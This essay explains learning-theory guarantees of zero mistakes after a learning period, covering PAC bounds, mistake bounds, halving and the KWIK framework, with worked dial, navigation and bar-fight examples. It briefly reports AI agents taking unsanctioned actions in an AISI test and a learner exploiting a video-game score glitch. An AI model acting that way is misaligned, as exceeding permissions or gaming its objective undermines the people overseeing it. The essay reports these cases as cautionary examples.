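# Guarantees of zero significant mistakes after a learning period: KWIK learning and its limits

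## The guarantee and the learning theory behind it

A learning system picks up its behaviour from examples, so its designers cannot tell from the program how it will handle a new input. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to prove how often a learner will err, after how many examples, and under what assumptions about the inputs. Some AI safety researchers want an unusually strong proof of this kind. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) described the guarantee they had in mind: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They granted that this may seem extreme for ordinary uses of machine learning, but argued that safety-critical systems need it because a small mistake there can have catastrophic results. They added that such guarantees have precedents and named one, the KWIK ("knows what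 it knows") framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in *Knows What It Knows* (2008).

The 2016 paper was a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It surveyed eight problems, including how to imitate humans reliably, limit side effects and help a human overseer judge a system's work. Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still hold for systems far more capable than those of the time. One example is a system searching for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would be content with a plan to rent computers for a broad search, but not with a plan that badly damaged the biosphere by multiplying robotic laboratories. Taylor and colleagues meant the zero-mistakes standard to apply to all eight problems, but it bears most directly on the first, inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to detect when its training data do not settle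 a case, and to ask a human only then.

In a parable that illustrates the problem, the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and the network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network was sorting the photographs by brightness.

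The tank story almost certainly never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992 and traces the likely origin to a question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In an email quoted in the post *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*, Fredkin claimed to be the source, saying he had stood up after a talk and suggested that the net had merely learned the weather. The story is still useful because it isolates the difficulty. The rules "Soviet" and "sunny" fit every training photograph equally well, so those photographs can't be used to tell the two rules apart. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects that its training data contains no Soviet tanks under cloud and requests a label for the first one it encounters.

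### A machine with 1,000 settings

For a smaller example where we can compute the numbers, suppose a machine has a dial with settings from 1 to 1,000. The machine is safe below some unknown setting and unsafe from that setting upwards. A learner has to say which settings are safe.

In the *online protocol* this happens in rounds. The environment (whatever produces the inputs) presents an input, here a dial setting. The learner predicts a label, "safe" or "unsafe". The environment then reveals the true label, and the next round begins. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) stresses that there is no separate training period, so the learner must predict from the first example.

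The *hypothesis class*, written H, is the set of rules the learner searches for the true one. For the machine, H has 1,000 rules, one for each setting at which the danger might begin. Rule 400 labels 399 safe and 400 unsafe. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with every label seen so far. Once the learner has seen that 200 is safe and 700 is unsafe, the danger must begin between 201 and 700 inclusive, so 500 rules remain. All 500 label 150 safe and 800 unsafe, but they differ on 450. In the tank parable, "Soviet" and "sunny" are both in the version space at the end of training, and they differ on a Soviet tank under cloud.

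*Realizability* is the assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. If the machine were unsafe between 300 and 350 and then safe again up to 600, none of the 1,000 rules would describe it, so a proof that assumes realizability would guarantee nothing about the learner's behaviour.

Theorists also have to make an assumption about where the inputs come from. *I.i.d. inputs* are independent draws from one fixed distribution. *Adversarial inputs* may be chosen in any way. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes the worst case as an adversary who knows every past input, prediction and label before choosing the next input. The adversarial setting also covers cases without malice, such as when the learner's own behaviour affects what it sees next. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they hear that the classifier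 is in service, and point to spammers, who already rewrite their messages to get past filters. When inputs change in these ways, they stop resembling the training data, and guarantees that assume i.i.d. inputs no longer hold.

### What a random sample buys

In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed the older of the two classical models, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It assumes i.i.d. inputs. The learner first receives a batch of labelled examples, then chooses one hypothesis and uses it on new inputs from the same distribution.

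Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain why the guarantee needs two tolerances. The first, ε, is the error rate allowed in the final hypothesis, since a finite sample will miss some fine detail of the distribution. The second, δ, is the probability that the guarantee fails, since the sample may be unrepresentative, for example by containing the same setting over and over. A class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm has, for every ε and δ, a sample size large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis it returns has an error rate of at most ε. The same sample size must work for every distribution and every possible true rule in H.

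For a finite class under realizability, any learner that picks a hypothesis consistent with the whole sample will do. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, give the sufficient number of examples m as

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the proof, we call a hypothesis bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A given bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

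With an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the bound for the machine is m ≥ 100 × (ln 1,000 + ln 20) = 100 × (6.91 + 3.00), or 991 labelled examples. A single bad rule has less than one chance in 20,000 of fitting all 991 examples, so with at most 1,000 bad rules, the chance that any of them does is under 5%.

The ln |H| term is needed because the learner chooses its hypothesis from many candidates. Schapire and Mittal illustrate this with a flawed argument for dropping the term, which says that the learner ends up with only one hypothesis, and the probability that one bad hypothesis fits the sample is at most e^(−εm), so 300 examples would be enough. The argument fails because the learner chose its hypothesis *because* it fitted the sample, so the examples are no longer independent evidence about it.

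It is a modest price, since it grows only with the logarithm. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that the predictors one could write as a C++ program of at most a billion bits form a finite class. At the same tolerances the formula asks for roughly 69 billion examples to learn any of them, which is a lot, but tiny beside the number of programs. (Finding a consistent program is another matter; the formula counts examples and ignores computation.)

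For many classes even the logarithm overstates the number of examples needed, because most hypotheses cannot be told apart on a given sample. Threshold rules, for example, can label any m dial settings in at most m + 1 of the 2^m conceivable ways. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) captures this as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single setting either label, but no threshold rule makes 300 unsafe and 600 safe. For i.i.d. inputs, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, even when it contains infinitely many hypotheses.

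For the machine, a threshold that fits the sample but has an error rate above 1% must lie too far to the left or right of the true one, with no sampled example between the two. Each of those events has probability at most e^(−m/100), so 100 × ln 40, or 369 examples, are enough. That number is the same whether the machine has 1,000 settings, a million, or a continuous dial.

### Halving the version space

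Littlestone dropped the assumption that inputs are a random sample and let an adversary choose them and their order. The learner predicts in every round, and the goal is to limit its total number of wrong predictions over a sequence of any length. An upper limit on that total is called a *mistake bound*.

The simplest learner with a good mistake bound is the halving algorithm. It keeps the version space, lets every hypothesis in it vote on the new input, and predicts with the majority. After the true label arrives, it deletes the hypotheses that voted wrongly. With 1,000 rules and realizability it makes at most 9 mistakes, whatever the inputs:

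1. The learner sides with the majority, so every mistake deletes at least half of the version space.
2. After m mistakes, therefore, at most 1,000/2^m rules remain.
3. No label ever deletes the true rule, so 1,000/2^m is at least 1; and since 2^10 is 1,024, m is at most 9.

In general the bound is log₂ |H|. An adversary can force all nine mistakes. It first asks about setting 500, on which the rules split evenly, and makes the true label the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. That leaves 500 rules. Repeating this at the middle of the remaining rules leaves 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1.

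A cleverer learner could not avoid these mistakes either. The adversary's plan is a tree in which each node holds an input, its two branches stand for the two labels, and, for every path, some hypothesis in H fits all the labels along it. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. *Littlestone's Dimension and Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) shows that an adversary who follows this tree and always declares the learner wrong forces as many mistakes as the tree is deep. It also shows that a refinement of halving never makes more mistakes than that. The refined algorithm predicts the label whose remaining hypotheses have the larger Littlestone dimension, instead of the label with more votes. Littlestone constructs a class of nine functions on which halving can make three mistakes and the refined algorithm at most two. For the 1,000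 thresholds, the dimension is 9 and plain halving is already optimal.

Thresholds show the difference between random and adversarial inputs. They have VC dimension 1 however fine the dial, and 369 random examples are always enough. Their Littlestone dimension grows with the number of settings, from 9 for a thousand to 19 for a million. On a continuous dial, an adversary can keep splitting the remaining interval forever, so no finite mistake bound exists. A class can therefore be PAC learnable without having a finite mistake bound, but Li and colleagues note that any algorithm with a mistake bound can be used to build a PAC learner for the same class.

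Halving is also often impractical for rich classes, because storing every hypothesis in the version space can take exponential memory, as Balsubramani observes of a close relative of the algorithm. For these classes, halving is mostly useful for proving what is possible.

All of this assumes realizability. Without it, every rule in H may keep making mistakes, so a learner cannot guarantee a fixed limit on its own. Theorists instead use *regret*, which is how much worse the learner did over the whole run than some reference policy would have done. In prediction, the reference is usually the single best hypothesis in H, picked with hindsight. Even low regret is sometimes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz recounts an old argument of Thomas Cover's with just two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". If the environment sets each label to the opposite of the learner's prediction, the learner is wrong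 in all T rounds while the better constant rule is wrong in at most half, so the regret is at least T/2. If instead the learner randomises and the environment fixes each label before seeing the prediction, an algorithm that weights the hypotheses by their record keeps its expected regret below √(T ln |H|). With the 1,000 rules and a million rounds, that bound is about 2,600 more mistakes than the best rule makes, or about a quarter of a percent of the rounds. Over more rounds that percentage falls, but the permitted number of extra mistakes keeps rising.

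### Never being wrong

Neither classical guarantee meets the 2016 wording. After its 991 examples, the PAC learner may still be wrong on one input in a hundred for as long as anyone uses the machine, and there is up to a 5% chance that it does worse. The halving learner makes at most nine mistakes in total, which sounds closer to "zero after a certain period", but nobody can say how long that period will last. Littlestone notes that the adversary may repeat one input as often as it likes before moving on. It could present setting 1,000, which every rule labels unsafe, a million times, and the learner would be right every time but could still be wrong when setting 500 finally came up.

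Neither learner also indicates which of its predictions are doubtful. The halving algorithm answers in the same way whether its hypotheses split 251 to 249 or agree unanimously, even though it has the vote count and, under realizability, a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. Li and colleagues based their third model on that difference. A KWIK learner may decline to answer a limited number of times, but it must not answer wrongly.

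## Why safety-critical systems need a bound on the number of mistakes

A KWIK learner stays accurate by asking questions that somebody has to answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on four claims, each of which is true of only some systems. First, some mistakes cannot be repaired, so their total number matters more than their average rate. Second, the system's own behaviour changes the inputs it meets, so guarantees that assume i.i.d. inputs no longer apply. Third, testing cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough. Fourth, questions to a supervisor are acceptable in situations where mistakes are not.

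### Totals and averages

Whether an error rate of one in a million is low enough depends on how many decisions the system makes. If each decision goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of making n decisions without an error is (1 − p)^n. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, uses the same formula for life-critical software. If p is one in a million, the chance of making a million decisions without an error is about 37%, and the chance of making ten million without one is about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of making a million decisions without an error, the error rate would have to be about one in a hundred million.

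A learner with any fixed error rate above zero will almost certainly make a mistake if it runs long enough, so the rate has to keep falling, and fall fast. If a learner errs in round t with probability 1/t, its average error rate tends to zero, but the expected number of mistakes is about 14 in the first million rounds and 21 in the first billion, and it grows without limit. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the expected total never exceeds 1.65.

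Regret bounds allow many more mistakes than that. A learner whose regret grows as √T may make 10,000 more mistakes than the reference policy in 10^8 rounds, although that averages only one extra mistake per 10,000 rounds. Taylor and colleagues have a similar complaint about conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. It can ensure that the set contains the true label about 95% of the time, but in a million decisions, about 50,000 sets would still omit it.

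Even a few events can be serious. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) declared a security incident after AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test conditions were deliberately permissive, and investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

Most engineers nevertheless accept some mistakes, as long as the expected harm is lower than that of the alternatives. Road traffic is an example. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, puts American road deaths in 2013 at 32,719, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars killed half as many people per mile, they would still make many fatal mistakes, but it would be hard to justify keeping them off the road until they made none. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes a similar argument, citing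 a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

That reasoning seems right for cars because the total harm is the sum of the harm from each crash. A crash today does not stop the cars from preventing crashes tomorrow, so a lower crash rate is better. Taylor and colleagues overstate their case when they call zero-mistake guarantees "indispensable in safety-critical systems" without distinguishing between kinds of system.

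A low error rate may not be enough when one mistake can cost more than the system would otherwise earn in its lifetime, or can end the run, as in models that multiply payoffs across rounds instead of adding them. Suppose each decision earns $1 and a mistake costs $1 billion. At an error rate of one in a million, the expected loss from mistakes is $1,000 per decision, and the system breaks even only at one in a billion. Someone who reasons from expected costs would also refuse to run it at one in a million, so their disagreement with someone who wants a bound on the number of mistakes is about how bad the worst mistake is.

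Engineers can also make single mistakes recoverable by putting further safeguards behind the system. If three programs vote and each fails once in a million runs, the vote goes wrong only about three times in a trillion runs, provided the programs fail independently. For programs that run once a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the vote has a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million over an hour. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100, even with the same failure rates for each program.

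It is reasonable to assume that hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies fails independently. That assumption is much harder to defend for design errors, since people who write programs to the same specification can make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testing can't easily rule out such coincidences either, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could watch them for a century and probably never see it happen.

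Learned systems that share training data could be especially prone to this. Three neural networks trained on the photographs in the tank parable might all learn to recognise the weather instead of tanks, and would then agree on the same wrong answers.

A physical barrier can do better than a vote. On the machine with 1,000 settings, a steel pin that stops the dial at 300 protects against any error above 300. But somebody has to know already that every setting up to 300 is safe, and the learner was supposed to find out where the danger begins. Safeguards therefore reduce the number of decisions that need a zero-mistake guarantee, sometimes by a lot, but they do not help with dangers nobody knew to guard against.

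### When the system chooses its own inputs

The dial also shows how a learner can meet its i.i.d. guarantee and still fail as soon as someone puts it in control. Suppose danger begins at 400, and the human operators who supplied the training examples picked a setting between 400 and 449 only once in a thousand rounds. A sample of 991 examples then has about a 37% chance of containing none of those settings. If the highest safe example is 399 and the lowest unsafe one is 450, the learner may conclude that danger begins at 450. On the operators' inputs, that rule has an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% that the PAC guarantee allows.

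Now suppose the machine produces more at higher settings, and the engineers let the learner run it at the highest setting it predicts is safe. The learner picks 449 every time, so the error rate goes from 0.1% to 100%, although the rule and the machine haven't changed. The PAC guarantee was true, but it applied only to the inputs that human operators chose.

Even though nobody in this example is hostile, the controller's search for the most productive setting that the rule labels safe tends to end at one that the rule has labelled wrongly. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem in a video game, where a learner trained to maximise its score may find a glitch that yields very high scores and neglect the parts of the game that the programmers cared about. They add that more capable systems are better at finding such loopholes, so the problem may get worse as the technology improves.

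The engineers could retrain the learner on the settings it now chooses, but they would have to run the machine at 449 to get the first correct label for that setting. Retraining is therefore suitable only for mistakes that are acceptable to make once.

### Where the mistakes fall

A mistake bound avoids this problem because it holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that depends on the learner's own choices. The halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes on the dial, but the bound doesn't determine which decisions will be wrong, and one of them may be pivotal, meaning that a great deal depends on it.

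A learner that uses its version space errs only where its remaining hypotheses disagree, on cases that its experience has not settled. Pivotal decisions are often such cases, because an emergency, a new kind of equipment or a first attempt at a larger task will look less like the training data than routine work does. If the nine mistakes fell at random among a million decisions, the chance of a mistake on a particular pivotal decision would be 9 in a million, which many people would accept, but the actual chance may be higher because the mistakes are concentrated in unfamiliar cases.

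For example, suppose the operators have run the machine at settings up to 300 for years and have never gone higher. The version space then holds 700 rules, one for each setting from 301 to 1,000 at which the danger could begin. When an emergency calls for setting 450, the halving algorithm predicts "safe", because 550 rules label that setting safe and 150 label it unsafe. If the danger begins at 400, the machine is wrecked, even though this is the learner's first mistake in years and is well within the bound.

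A better mistake bound would not have helped much. Even a learner guaranteed to make at most one mistake could have made this one. The learner could not have found out what happens at 450 from any amount of practice between 1 and 300, so it could have reliably avoided the mistake only by withholding a prediction.

### What testing can and cannot show

Perhaps one could do without a proof and test the system until it has earned trust. Kalra and Paddock give the standard formula for how much testing this takes. To show with confidence C that a system works with probability at least R in each unit of use, the testers need

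n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

units in a row without a failure. At 95% confidence, n comes to roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. A system exactly at the limit would fail three times on average in a test of that length, and the chance of seeing no failures when one expects three is about 5%.

To show a failure rate below 10^−9 per hour, testers would therefore need about 3 billion failure-free hours. One unit running continuously would take about 340,000 years, and 10,000 units would take 34 years. Butler and Finelli report that life-critical applications have historically required failure probabilities of 10^−7 to 10^−9 for missions of one to ten hours.

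They also examine a less demanding method, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. This is much like a learner correcting itself after every mistake. In one program they discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

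The numbers are smaller for cars but still large. RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock did not mention Butler and Finelli, who had made the corresponding argument in aerospace more than two decades earlier.

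By the end of June 2026, Waymo's count of miles without a human driver had grown to 271.3 million, close to RAND's figure. Compared with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside body, examined about 50 million of the earlier driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the institute's results, which were 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police and 81% fewer with injuries.

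These results are good evidence about common crashes but much weaker evidence about the rarest ones. The 95% figure implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The 271.3 million miles therefore can't be treated as the failure-free run in RAND's calculation. The total also combines successive software releases, whereas the formula applies to a system that stays the same.

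A second message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticises RAND's arithmetic for treating the car as a complete unknown. Nobody builds a vehicle without many precautions, so test miles should add to whatever confidence the engineers already had. This is a fair point, and it makes the source of that earlier confidence important. A mathematical guarantee about the learning algorithm could be one source, if there were evidence for its assumptions. Testing alone will not supply the rest of the confidence needed. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability one can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, a safety standard that recommends probabilistic testing, includes a warning about how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

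Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's required failure probability of 10^−9 over ten hours takes over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a system with one input a day. That is still more than 400 million test cases, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. The test cases must also resemble the inputs the system will get in use, which is difficult to arrange if its own decisions determine those inputs.

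### The price of asking

Suppose a question costs q, a mistake costs M, and the learner's prediction would be wrong with probability p. Asking is worthwhile whenever pM is greater than q. If a few minutes of an expert's time costs $10 and a mistake costs $1 billion, the learner should ask whenever its chance of error is above one in 100 million. It is unlikely to be able to estimate probabilities that small, so a cruder policy of asking whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree makes sense. Under realizability, one of those hypotheses is correct, so the learner can safely answer when they all agree.

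Waymo's cars can ask a human agent for more information in unusual situations, and the company credits this remote assistance with helping it expand safely. Other systems cannot wait for an answer. Butler and Finelli say that digital flight control receives ten or more inputs a second, which is too fast for any supervisor to label them. A learner in that position needs a safe action to take until the answer arrives, and an aircraft in flight may not have one.

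If a system asks too often, its human operators may switch it off or start approving whatever it proposes. IIHS describes a related problem in cars with partial automation, where the monotony of supervising leads to attention fatigue and many drivers trust the technology too much. Those drivers watch continuously rather than answer occasional questions, but someone who receives hundreds of near-identical questions a day may be no more attentive. Carelessly approving the wrong proposal would then cause the mistake that asking was meant to prevent.

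There is good reason to limit the total number of questions a system asks, as well as the number of mistakes it makes. A system that makes a million decisions a day and asks about 1% of them sends its supervisors 10,000 questions a day for as long as it runs. With a lifetime limit of 1,000 questions, it could still burden them for a while, but the questions would stop. The KWIK framework requires such a limit. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016, however, that efficient algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions.

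## The KWIK model: definition, algorithms and bounds

A KWIK learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H and the tolerances ε and δ before a run begins. The run then goes as follows:

1. The environment picks the true rule from H and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment picks an input.
3. The learner gives an answer or abstains (⊥).
4. An answer has to be within ε of the true value. One answer outside that margin fails the whole run, however many good ones came before it.
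5. After an abstention, the learner sees a label for the input. After an answer, it sees nothing.
6. The environment picks the next input, and the run continues from step 3 without a fixed end.

The environment may pick both the rule and the inputs adversarially. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the learner's probability of failing a run must be at most δ, and its abstentions over the whole run must never exceed a limit B(ε, δ), called the KWIK bound. Ideally, this bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H. It must hold even if the true rule lies outside H, although the learner's answers may then be wrong.

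Step 5 makes the model stricter than Littlestone's online protocol, in which the learner gets a label after every prediction. A KWIK learner must determine the answer before it predicts, because it gets no label after a wrong prediction and so has no feedback to correct the error if the same input recurs.

A learner that meets the definition also has a mistake bound, because it makes at most B(ε, δ) mistakes if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. But converting a mistake bound into a KWIK bound can require exponentially many abstentions.

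Some learners could abstain before the KWIK model appeared in 2008, but their guarantees were weaker. In selective sampling, the learner requests labels at random, with a probability that changes over time, and the theory bounds the expected number of mistakes and requests. In the "sleeping experts" setting, a predictor may abstain in a round but need not learn anything from it. Li and colleagues point out that none of this work applies to KWIK unmodified, because a KWIK learner must, with high probability, never make a mistake.

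### A best guess that is never corrected

A small navigation problem shows what goes wrong when a learner fits one best guess and acts on it. An agent repeatedly travels from a starting point to a destination by one of three paths, and its goal is to take the path with the lowest total cost. Each edge on the map has three features, each 0 or 1, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent can see the map and all the features, but it does not know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0, and it learns an edge's cost only by crossing it.

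All three paths share four edges with the features [1,1,1], which cost 3 each. They differ in what follows:

| Path | Remaining edges | True total cost | Cost if the weights were 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0,0,1] and [0,0,1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1,0,0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0,1,1] and [0,0,0] | 14 | 14 |

(One sentence of the 2008 paper puts the bottom path at 15, but its edges add up to 14, and so does the paper's own derivation.)

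Suppose the agent starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It observes a cost of 3 four times and a cost of 1 once. The weights 1, 1, 1 fit all five observations perfectly, and regression could well return them. If it does, the middle path has the lowest predicted cost, so the agent keeps taking it and observing the same five costs forever. It never takes the path whose costs would show that the weights are wrong, because the weights predict a higher cost there.

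A KWIK agent works out which costs it can deduce from its observations without knowing the weights. The features [0,1,1] are [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], so that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2, and the bottom path must cost 14. No combination of the observed edges gives [0,0,1], so the cost of the top path is still unknown. The agent provisionally assumes that unknown edges cost 0, which makes the top path look cheapest, so it tries that path. It observes a cost of 0 for [0,0,1] and can now solve for all three weights.

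With d features, in each episode of this kind the agent either follows an optimal path or encounters an edge whose feature vector is linearly independent of all the earlier ones. At most d feature vectors can be linearly independent, so the agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times. In this example, d is 3 and the agent takes a suboptimal path once.

### Learning from exact labels

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. The learner stores every label it receives, repeats the stored label when an input recurs, and abstains on every new input. Its bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs, which is 1,000 for the machine with the dial. Memorization works for any rule because it never generalises from one input to another, so a learner that has seen that 500 is safe would still abstain on 499.

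Enumeration does generalise, because it uses the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with every label seen so far. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same label for an input, the learner answers with that label. If any two differ, it abstains, sees the true label and deletes the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis but, under realizability, never the true one, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. With 1,000 rules for the dial, it abstains at most 999 times.

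The environment can force all 999 abstentions. Suppose the danger begins at 1,000 and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 999. At setting 1, the rule "danger begins at 1" predicts unsafe and the other 999 rules predict safe, so the learner abstains. The label "safe" then eliminates only that one rule. The same thing happens at each later setting until one rule is left. Ten abstentions would have been enough if the inputs had fallen in the middle of the remaining rules, but a KWIK learner does not choose its inputs. Increasing order is also natural, since someone carefully starting up an unfamiliar machine would turn the dial up one notch at a time.

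Enumeration abstains on any disagreement, however lopsided. It abstains when the rules split 999 to 1, as on the first input above, and it would also have abstained on the emergency setting of 450 that the halving algorithm got wrong.

How much a hypothesis class reduces abstentions compared with memorization depends on the problem. In the dial problem, it lowers the worst-case number by only one. Li and colleagues give an example where the reduction is very large. A bar has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also present. The learner has to predict from the list of those present whether a fight will break out, without knowing who the instigator and peacemaker are.

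With 20 patrons there are 2^20 possible groups, so memorization may need 1,048,576 abstentions. Enumeration abstains at most 379 times, because there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker. When all 20 patrons are present, the learner can answer without any data, since the peacemaker must be among them and every hypothesis therefore predicts a quiet evening. The bound of 379 is loose, because the first label the learner receives after abstaining always rules out at least 19 of the 380 pairs.

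A finite KWIK bound may exist even for an infinite class over infinitely many inputs, where neither memorization nor enumeration works. Suppose the hidden rule is a point on a plane, say (3, 4), and the learner has to predict each input's distance from it.

- The first input is (0, 0). The learner abstains and sees the distance, 5, which places the hidden point on a circle.
- The second input is (6, 0). The learner abstains and sees 5 again. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so only two hypotheses remain out of infinitely many.
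- The third input is (10, 0). It is equally far from both candidates, so the learner can answer, about 8.06, without knowing which of them is right.
- The fourth input is (3, 1), which is 3 from one candidate and 5 from the other. The learner abstains for the last time, sees 3, and knows the point.

The learner needs at most three abstentions on a plane and at most d + 1 in d dimensions. An environment could postpone the third abstention for a million rounds by supplying only inputs on the line through the first two points, but the learner would answer those inputs correctly. The KWIK bound limits the number of abstentions without limiting when they occur.

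### Noisy labels

So far, each label has given the correct output for its input. But many quantities a learner might have to predict are probabilities, and a label then gives only the outcome of a single trial.

The basic case is a biased coin with an unknown probability of heads, p. The learner has to state p to within ε. (It does not have to call the next toss, which nobody could do reliably.) Each abstention buys one toss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, puts the chance that the observed frequency after T tosses is off by more than ε at 2e^(−2Tε²) or less. Setting this equal to δ gives the number of abstentions:

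T = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

After T tosses, the learner outputs the observed frequency from then on. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it needs 185 tosses, whereas one observation would be enough if the label gave the exact probability.

Making the estimate more precise requires many more abstentions than making it more certain. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million raises the number of abstentions from 185 to 726. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01, with δ still at 5%, raises it from 185 to about 18,400, because halving the error requires four times as many tosses.

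Noise is harder to handle when the learner combines observations, as the navigating agent did when it subtracted one cost from another. Suppose the learner has seen costs for the features [1, 0] and [1, 0.01] and has to predict the cost for [0, 1]. Without noise, the answer is exactly 100 times the difference between the two observed costs. But if each observed cost is off by only 0.1, the prediction can be off by 20, which makes the observations nearly useless for this prediction.

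Alexander Strehl and Littman found a KWIK algorithm for linear regression with noise. It fits the weights by least squares but answers only when two measures of certainty are high. One reflects how many earlier samples lie near the new input, and the other how well suited those samples are to a least-squares estimate. Otherwise, it abstains and collects another noisy observation. Li and colleagues give the bound as Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For three features and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is 270,000, compared with a bound of 3 without noise.

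These are upper bounds, so a learner might need far fewer abstentions. The 2008 paper gives no general way to turn a KWIK algorithm for exact labels into one that tolerates noise, and lists this as an open problem. Li and colleagues had no bound for noisy distances even in the hidden-point problem on the plane, which takes three abstentions when the distances are exact.

### Building large learners from small ones

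Few interesting problems consist of a single coin or dial. Much of the framework's usefulness comes from methods for combining KWIK learners into a larger KWIK learner, whose bound follows from the bounds of its parts.

If the parts deal with separate kinds of input, the *input-partition* algorithm can run a separate learner for each part side by side. For example, three machines, each with its own dial of 1,000 settings, need three enumeration learners and at most 3 × 999 = 2,997 abstentions. When the parts are noisy, each learner may fail with some probability, and those probabilities can add up, so each of the k learners gets a failure allowance of δ/k instead of δ. The resulting increase in abstentions is small because δ appears only inside a logarithm in bounds such as the coin learner's.

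The *cross-product* algorithm handles inputs and outputs with several components, such as one machine with three independent dials and a separate safe-or-unsafe label for each. The combined learner abstains whenever the learner for any component does. It also abstains at most 2,997 times. A single enumeration learner for the whole panel would have to store a billion combinations of rules, and its |H| − 1 bound would be 999,999,999 abstentions. Splitting the problem this way requires knowing that the dials do not affect one another.

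Sometimes a designer does not know which kind of rule is the true one. The *union* algorithm runs one learner for each of k candidate classes and answers only if all the learners give the same answer. If any of them abstains, or if two disagree, it abstains as well, passes the label to those that asked for it and discards any learner whose answer was wrong. Its bound is the sum of the parts' bounds plus k − 1, since there can be at most k − 1 disagreements before one learner is left. (The 2008 text misprints the extra term as 1 − k, and the 2011 journal version has it right.)

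Li and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of functions on the real line. One class contains the functions that measure the input's distance from a hidden point c, and the other contains all straight-line functions. Both learners abstain on the first two inputs, 2 and 8, and receive the labels 2 and 4. Only c = 4 then fits in the first class, and only the line with slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3 fits in the second. On the input 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the straight-line learner predicts 5/3, so the combined learner abstains, receives the label 3 and discards the straight-line class.

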